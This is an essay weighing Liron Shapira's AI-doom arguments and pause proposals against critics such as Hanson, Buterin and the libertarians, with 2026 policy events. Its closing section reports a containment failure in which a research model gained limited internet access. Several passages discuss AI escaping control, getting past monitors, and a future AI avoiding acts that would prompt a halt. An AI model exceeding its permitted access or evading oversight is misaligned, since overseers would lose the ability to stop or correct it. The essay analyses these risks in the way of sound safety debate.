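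The government's action did set a precedent. Lawfare, a publication about law and national security, noted that the government had never before enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model. But it wasn't a precedent for the pause Shapira wants, because the government took away a model people were already using and didn't stop Anthropic from training the next one.

### The objection from state power

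Narayanan agreed that the industry had been a little delusional to think the government would leave it alone, but he called the action "a little bit of a small tyranny" because it looked selective and almost vengeful. Frazier (2026), in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, made the libertarian case in more detail for the Cato Institute, a think tank. He argued that people should be able to know the rules they live under and plan around them, but nobody had expected this decision, and the public learned of it from Anthropic, not the government. He doubted that Congress meant export law to cover AI models. He also argued that the government should treat like cases alike, but it had singled out Anthropic even though other companies also offered models with advanced hacking abilities.

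Shapira concedes most of this and thinks the precedent is worth it. But governments can use the same power for other purposes. Bove reported that earlier in the year the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. A government that can switch off a company's products without giving detailed reasons can also press that company to drop its safety rules. Shapira should worry about this even if he doesn't care about libertarianism.

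Frazier's point about like cases matters even more to a supporter of a pause. If officials stop only one company, its competitors will keep training better models. A pause needs rules that apply to everybody and last for years, whereas this action applied to one company and ended after 18 days. In *Leviathan Waking*, an essay published on Hyperdimensional, the policy writer Dean Ball asked readers to imagine an America with a large drug industry and no agency to license drugs. If a dangerous drug appeared there, officials would have to improvise, much as they did with Fable.

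The action had some of the effect Shapira hoped for. Anthropic said on 12 June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair process set out in law, and on 30 June it asked for strong regulation of all frontier developers. It also criticized the standard used against Fable, warning that it would stop nearly all new frontier models if the government applied it to everyone. Shapira would probably see that as a reason to apply it.

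### Enforcing a treaty by force

States would have to enforce a worldwide pause against one another. In *Time* magazine in March 2023, Yudkowsky proposed an international agreement to limit the computing power used to train AI, and wrote that countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike". The line became controversial again in April 2026, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Shapira condemned the attack. He then offered to debate anyone who thought that people like him had called for violence, and the AI engineer John Alioto accepted.

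In *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?*, Shapira said he opposed all lawless violence and supported force only as a last resort, against someone who had egregiously broken an established policy. He argued that every strictly enforced rule works this way. In his view, a treaty can lead to many outcomes, and it is misleading to call the whole proposal a call for violence because one of them includes an airstrike.

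Alioto thought that violent language discredits a cause and that Shapira had no sound basis for a 50% P(doom). He also objected that Yudkowsky had made no exception for allies, people working in the data centres, or countries that had never signed. He asked whether Shapira would bomb a data centre under the Kremlin if Russia had never signed.

Shapira's comparison with ordinary law works well for a country that signs a treaty and then cheats, but less well for one that never signed, and Yudkowsky's passage expressly mentions "a country outside the agreement". Libertarians care a great deal about that difference, because a country that never signed has not consented to the rules. Shapira could still defend an airstrike on such a country as self-defence, but only if its data centre were as dangerous as he thinks.

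## Is the distinction coherent?

A person can favour technology in general and oppose one technology without contradiction. Somebody who thinks medicines do far more good than harm may still want one drug off the market. Whether superintelligent AI should be the exception is a separate question that depends on what such an AI would do.

Shapira's critics have argued with him about AI, but rarely about whether he is a techno-optimist. The economist Robin Hanson and Prakash Narayanan both doubt that AI will end in disaster, but neither seems to have said that a person with Shapira's fears can't be a techno-optimist. Narayanan was in the conversation when Nathan Labenz called Shapira one on air, and he didn't object. The accelerationists' complaint about an "illegal exception" comes closer to disputing the label, but the phrase is from Shapira's own summary of their view, and the complaint is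 also about whether AI could be as bad as he thinks.

The size of the exception does make the label "techno-optimist" questionable. Techno-optimism is a view about technology's overall effect over time, and someone who sees a 50% chance of losing nearly everything can't be confident that this effect will be good. Shapira is optimistic about almost every technology taken individually, but he thinks their combined effect is about as likely to be terrible as good.

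### Hanson's outside view

Hanson debated Yudkowsky about foom in 2008 and took up the subject again with Shapira in July 2024. Shapira put his P(doom) at about 50% and called Hanson's figure of under 1% "shockingly different".

Hanson relies on the outside view, forecasting from how similar cases turned out, and the cases he uses are past eras of economic growth. The world economy began to double much faster when people took up farming, and faster again after the Industrial Revolution. He expects another jump, which could cut the doubling time from 15 years to two months. An economy that doubled every two months would be 64 times larger after a year, so Hanson is predicting a future very different from the recent past.

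Hanson and Shapira disagree about whether people would share in that growth. Hanson argued that growth comes from collecting innovations and spreading them, and that small parts of the world can't easily grow faster than the rest. Shapira answered that this holds only among humans. Apes have had no part in the growth of the human economy, and horses stopped having one when people no longer needed them for transport.

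Hanson also argued that doom requires seven things to go wrong. If each has a 50% chance and they are independent, the chance of all seven is 0.8%. Shapira replied that they aren't independent. For example, an AI that has improved enormously and doesn't share human values would probably also get past the people monitoring it. If the first has a 50% chance and each of the other six has a 90% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all seven rises to 27%.

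Hanson expected plenty of warning, too. In an older interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he thought human-level AI was at least a century away and unlikely to arrive suddenly, because most innovation consists of many small improvements. In the 2024 debate he suggested waiting until AI began to take jobs faster. Shapira compared this to tigers noticing the Industrial Revolution. They would have a few decades to respond, but they adapt by natural selection, which takes hundreds of thousands of years. The comparison is unfair to people, who can pass a law in weeks. Still, Hanson's plan works only if the time between AI replacing workers and AI escaping control is much longer than governments take to act.

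### Which past cases are similar enough?

A forecaster who uses the outside view has to choose a reference class, the set of past cases to treat as similar. Shapira saw before the debate that this choice is difficult. The chapter list of Doom Debates' *Preparing for my AI Doom Debate with Robin Hanson* includes the question "Aren't there many other possible outside views?"

In a suitable class, whatever produced the past outcomes should also be at work in the new case. The class should include failures as well as successes, and enough cases to tell a pattern from an accident. Superintelligent AI doesn't fit any of the obvious classes well:

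| Past cases | Forecast for AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| New technologies | People will correct the harm | Humans chose the goals every time |
| Jumps in economic growth | Another jump, which people share | Very few cases, all led by humans |
| A species much more capable than the rest | The less capable lose control | One case, and nobody designed humans to serve apes |
| Narrow escapes from disaster | Society will cope again | Nobody would be left to record a total failure |

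Hanson's growth data are good evidence about how fast an economy can change while people run it. They are little help in predicting what happens when people don't, because people have run the economy for as long as it has been growing. This weakens the case for a P(doom) under 1%, but Shapira still needs his argument about training and control to justify 50%.

The last row of the table comes from Shapira's dispute with Roon, a pseudonymous writer at OpenAI. Roon suggested that people who keep saying "we got lucky" should consider whether society has some way of avoiding catastrophe that they can't see. Shapira answered in *Live Q&A*, a livestream of 24 April 2026, with a story from when he was seven. He had noticed that the automatic doors at the grocery store always opened before he reached them, so he ran at them as fast as he could. He hit the doors, and an alarm went off. The story shows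 why a record of coping with slower or smaller dangers may not extend to a faster one, though it doesn't refute Roon, since the doors did work at walking speed.

Shapira uses the outside view himself when he thinks the cases fit. On his March 2026 livestream, a caller hoped that serious people were quietly working to keep everyone safe. Shapira told him to look at what such people had done before. He admired how governments got COVID vaccines out in under a year, but said they then botched the rollout and failed to prepare for the next pandemic. The record of human institutions suits the question better than most reference classes, because such institutions would also have to deal with AI. But Shapira picked mostly failures, and the caller pointed out that the United States had prevented large-scale terrorist attacks.

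### No moment feels right to stop

Shapira admits that following his advice would have meant going without things he now values. He told Labenz in June 2026 that three years earlier he would have thought it prudent to pause, and he conceded that there was "no natural point in terms of when it feels right to stop". He compared stopping to a food influencer's habit of eating one chocolate, feeling bummed that it is over, and not reaching for another.

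The Icarus curve predicts this feeling. If life keeps improving until AI escapes control, every new model will look worth having, including the last one. Three good years also don't prove that a pause in 2023 would have been a mistake. Turning down a bet with a one-in-six chance of death isn't a mistake just because the bet would have paid off.

The good years are still some evidence against the danger, but how much depends on how dangerous Shapira thought the early models were. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in 2023 someone considered two views equally likely: that new generations of AI carry no risk of catastrophe, or that each one carries a 20% risk. After three safe generations, the chance that the second view is right falls from 50% to 34%. If the risk under the second view were only 2% for each of the first three generations, with most of the danger coming later, that chance would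 fall only to 48.5%.

Shapira's forecast is closer to the 2% version, because he puts the danger at the point where AI surpasses people. But he also worried about the next model, telling Theo Jaffee in December 2023 that GPT-4 was not at the danger level and "maybe GPT-5 will be". He gave no probability, so nobody can say exactly how much he should have changed his mind when GPT-5 turned out to be safe.

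Shapira has changed his position on one point. In the March 2026 livestream, a caller known as EJJ questioned instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to seek power and resources. EJJ imagined a robot sent to fetch a coffee. The robot could take over the world and ban cars to make the road safe to cross, but wearing a bright vest would take much less effort. Shapira agreed that Claude Code already achieved many goals without grabbing power, and said this had gone better than he had feared.

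Shapira still thought one AI that got loose would be enough. A nuclear explosion ends when the fuel runs out, he said, whereas a self-improving AI could keep expanding through the visible universe. EJJ suggested an earlier limit. An AI that improves itself needs some measure of success, and it may get better at scoring well on that measure without getting better at anything else. That could well slow self-improvement, but Shapira also fears an AI that pursues a faulty measure with great skill.

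The lack of a stopping point is a bigger problem for policy than for the coherence of Shapira's position. He would have stopped in 2023 and would stop in 2026, each time keeping the models that already existed. He can consistently refuse further risk while keeping the benefits of risks already taken. But a government that gets the same advice every year can't tell from it how near the danger is.

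Shapira's answer, which he credits to Yudkowsky's institute, is "we don't know when to stop, so let's get ready to stop". Preparing is easier to justify than stopping because it means giving up much less and doesn't depend on knowing where the danger begins. He also argued that waiting makes a pause harder to organise. Each release may bring companies closer to the breakthrough after which AI takes over the research, leaving less time to act.

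His own numbers also limit how long a pause he can justify. In April he said that almost nothing realistic would get his P(doom) below 30%, so a pause could take at most 20 points off his usual 50%. On the invented figures used earlier to weigh a pause against nuclear risk, that would easily justify a ten-year pause, which needed a cut of 5.8 points, but not a fifty-year one, which needed 37.

### Buterin's alternative

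Vitalik Buterin also treats AI as a special case. He published *My techno-optimism* in November 2023, and Fortune (2023) described it as a 10,000-word response to Andreessen's manifesto. In one section heading he calls AI "fundamentally different from other tech", and in another he warns that delaying technology is very harmful. His P(doom) was then about 10%.

Unlike Shapira, Buterin proposed one rule for all technologies. His rule, defensive accelerationism (d/acc), is to speed up technologies that protect people ahead of those that help attackers or concentrate power. In his newsletter, *Import AI 351*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2023) summarised Buterin's essay as rejecting both mindless acceleration and a pause that leads towards world government. Buterin wanted defences against pandemics, disinformation and the centralisation of power. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #27* likewise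 reported that he opposed giving governments control of AI as a way to protect everyone.

Buterin's rule is tidier than welcoming technology in general and banning one kind. Vaccines do well under it and engineered viruses do badly, without a special exception for either. Shapira could offer his own general rule, that people should go slowly wherever they can't correct a mistake. He comes close to it when he talks about nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, but he has worked it out only for AI.

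Shapira told Jaffee that he was a fan of the essay, but thought it described the problem well and offered little as a solution. If the AI defending people can solve problems in general, he said, "there's no containment boundary". Unlike a vaccine, which can only immunise, a general problem-solver can work towards any goal. Shapira argued that the part that specifies the goal is tiny compared with the machinery for achieving it, so a few sentences of English might be enough to turn a defender into an attacker.

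Jaffee asked what would happen if the AI were only slightly more powerful than people. Shapira said a hacker could still make a small change that set it off, or its owners could do so by accident. Asked for empirical evidence, he offered an analogy with air crews who fly nuclear bombs and trust the safety catches. Claude Mythos provides some better evidence, since a model that can find software flaws for a defender can also find them for a thief.

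His reply is an argument against relying on a powerful AI as a guardian. It doesn't apply to vaccines or secure software that people can build without one. In June 2026, Shapira told Peter Clarke that an AI could plausibly kill everyone with a plague if it struck "before our defenses come up", so he must think defences would make some difference. But he expects a superintelligent AI to find another way. He takes a similar view of Buck Shlegeris's research at Redwood Research on how to catch untrustworthy AIs before they escape. Shapira isn't against it, and thinks it might gain a few years.

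Buterin has since moved closer to Shapira on policy. Bitcoinist reported that he would support a "soft pause" button for industrial-scale hardware if he became convinced that making companies liable for harm was not enough. The most powerful AI machines would need signatures from several international bodies every week, and withholding them could cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Shapira's scheme for chips that need regular authorisation is much the same. They differ mainly on timing, since Buterin would use the button in an emergency and Shapira would halt development now.

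Buterin is still an accelerationist of a sort. In *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, an a16z crypto podcast from April 2026, he debated Guillaume Verdon on how to accelerate and argued for more care.

### Does the exception stay narrow?

On 25 March 2026, during Shapira's livestream, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on new data centres. Sanders spoke about jobs, the environment and "our very survival as human beings". Shapira put the press conference on screen and was pleased. He disagrees with Sanders's socialism, but thought Sanders was reacting as a sane, normal person would.

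Shapira welcomed the politicians' alarm but didn't accept most of the reasons for the moratorium. He called the worry about local water supplies "kind of misguided", and told people concerned about inequality that a data centre probably helps the local economy. He would prefer "a treaty where nobody builds data centers". His producer, Ori, remarked that the proposal was mostly about protecting jobs and was quite different from one that would address Shapira's concerns. Shapira's response to the moratorium is good evidence that he hasn't become a general opponent of technology.

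However, the treaty he suggested is much broader than his objection. Companies also need data centres to run the models that already exist, and he wants people to keep using those. If nobody could build another data centre, that use would eventually stop growing. A ban on training more capable models would fit his reasons better, though inspectors would find it harder to check than a ban on construction. Shapira was thinking aloud on a livestream, so it would be wrong to read much into his wording.

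A month later, a viewer asked whether a ban on training might push companies to research a gentler kind of AI. Shapira went further, saying he would also want to ban frontier research and monitor existing data centres, although the idea felt "icky as hell". EJJ warned that people like Shapira would end up lobbying for a surveillance state on the basis of speculation. Shapira answered that assuming AI would be safe was just as speculative. He also borrowed Yudkowsky's point that controls on nuclear weapons haven't made ordinary life much worse.

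The nuclear comparison is reasonable as long as dangerous AI requires huge data centres, which governments can find and inspect. But Shapira doesn't expect that requirement to last. In the same livestream he guessed that the worst computer in his house, perhaps an iPad from 2012, could run a smarter algorithm than the one in his head. If he is right, and somebody discovers the algorithm, inspectors would have to watch household electronics as well. Controlling uranium enrichment has never required searching homes. Although Shapira's exception covers only one technology, enforcing it could therefore mean controlling most computers. Anyone who agrees with him on libertarian grounds about everything else has good reason to want the pause to be short.

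### Has the break begun?

Shapira predicts that AI will become able to pursue a large goal from start to finish without further instructions, and that it will then stop being reliably helpful. Two events from the autumn of 2026 are relevant to this prediction.

In November, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. That was about an hour in March 2025. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models have now reached up to 27 hours, and METR found that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued, models would reach 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, in the autumn of 2028.

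The result supports Shapira on timing. In June he said that AI's inability to work for long without instructions was one of the main things holding it back, and that limitation is shrinking quickly. The result also makes Hanson's forecast of a century or more look far too long. But METR's tasks largely involve software, and a model that fails half the time is some way from running a company alone. The findings show fast, fairly steady growth, with no sudden jump. They also can't show whether models will stay helpful, because a time horizon measures what a model can do, not what it would do if nobody could stop it.

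The other event was a containment failure in which a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026. According to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, frontier training now runs without a live internet connection, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the barriers. A central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

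The incident shows that a leading company can lose some control of a model before the public sees it. It also shows that people could still notice the problem, stop, and change their methods, which is the trial and error that Shapira expects to fail. Getting onto the internet doesn't prove that the model had turned against anyone, since a program may use an open connection just to finish its task. The successful halt is also weak evidence that people could stop a future AI that plans better than its makers, because such an AI might avoid doing anything that would make them try to stop it.
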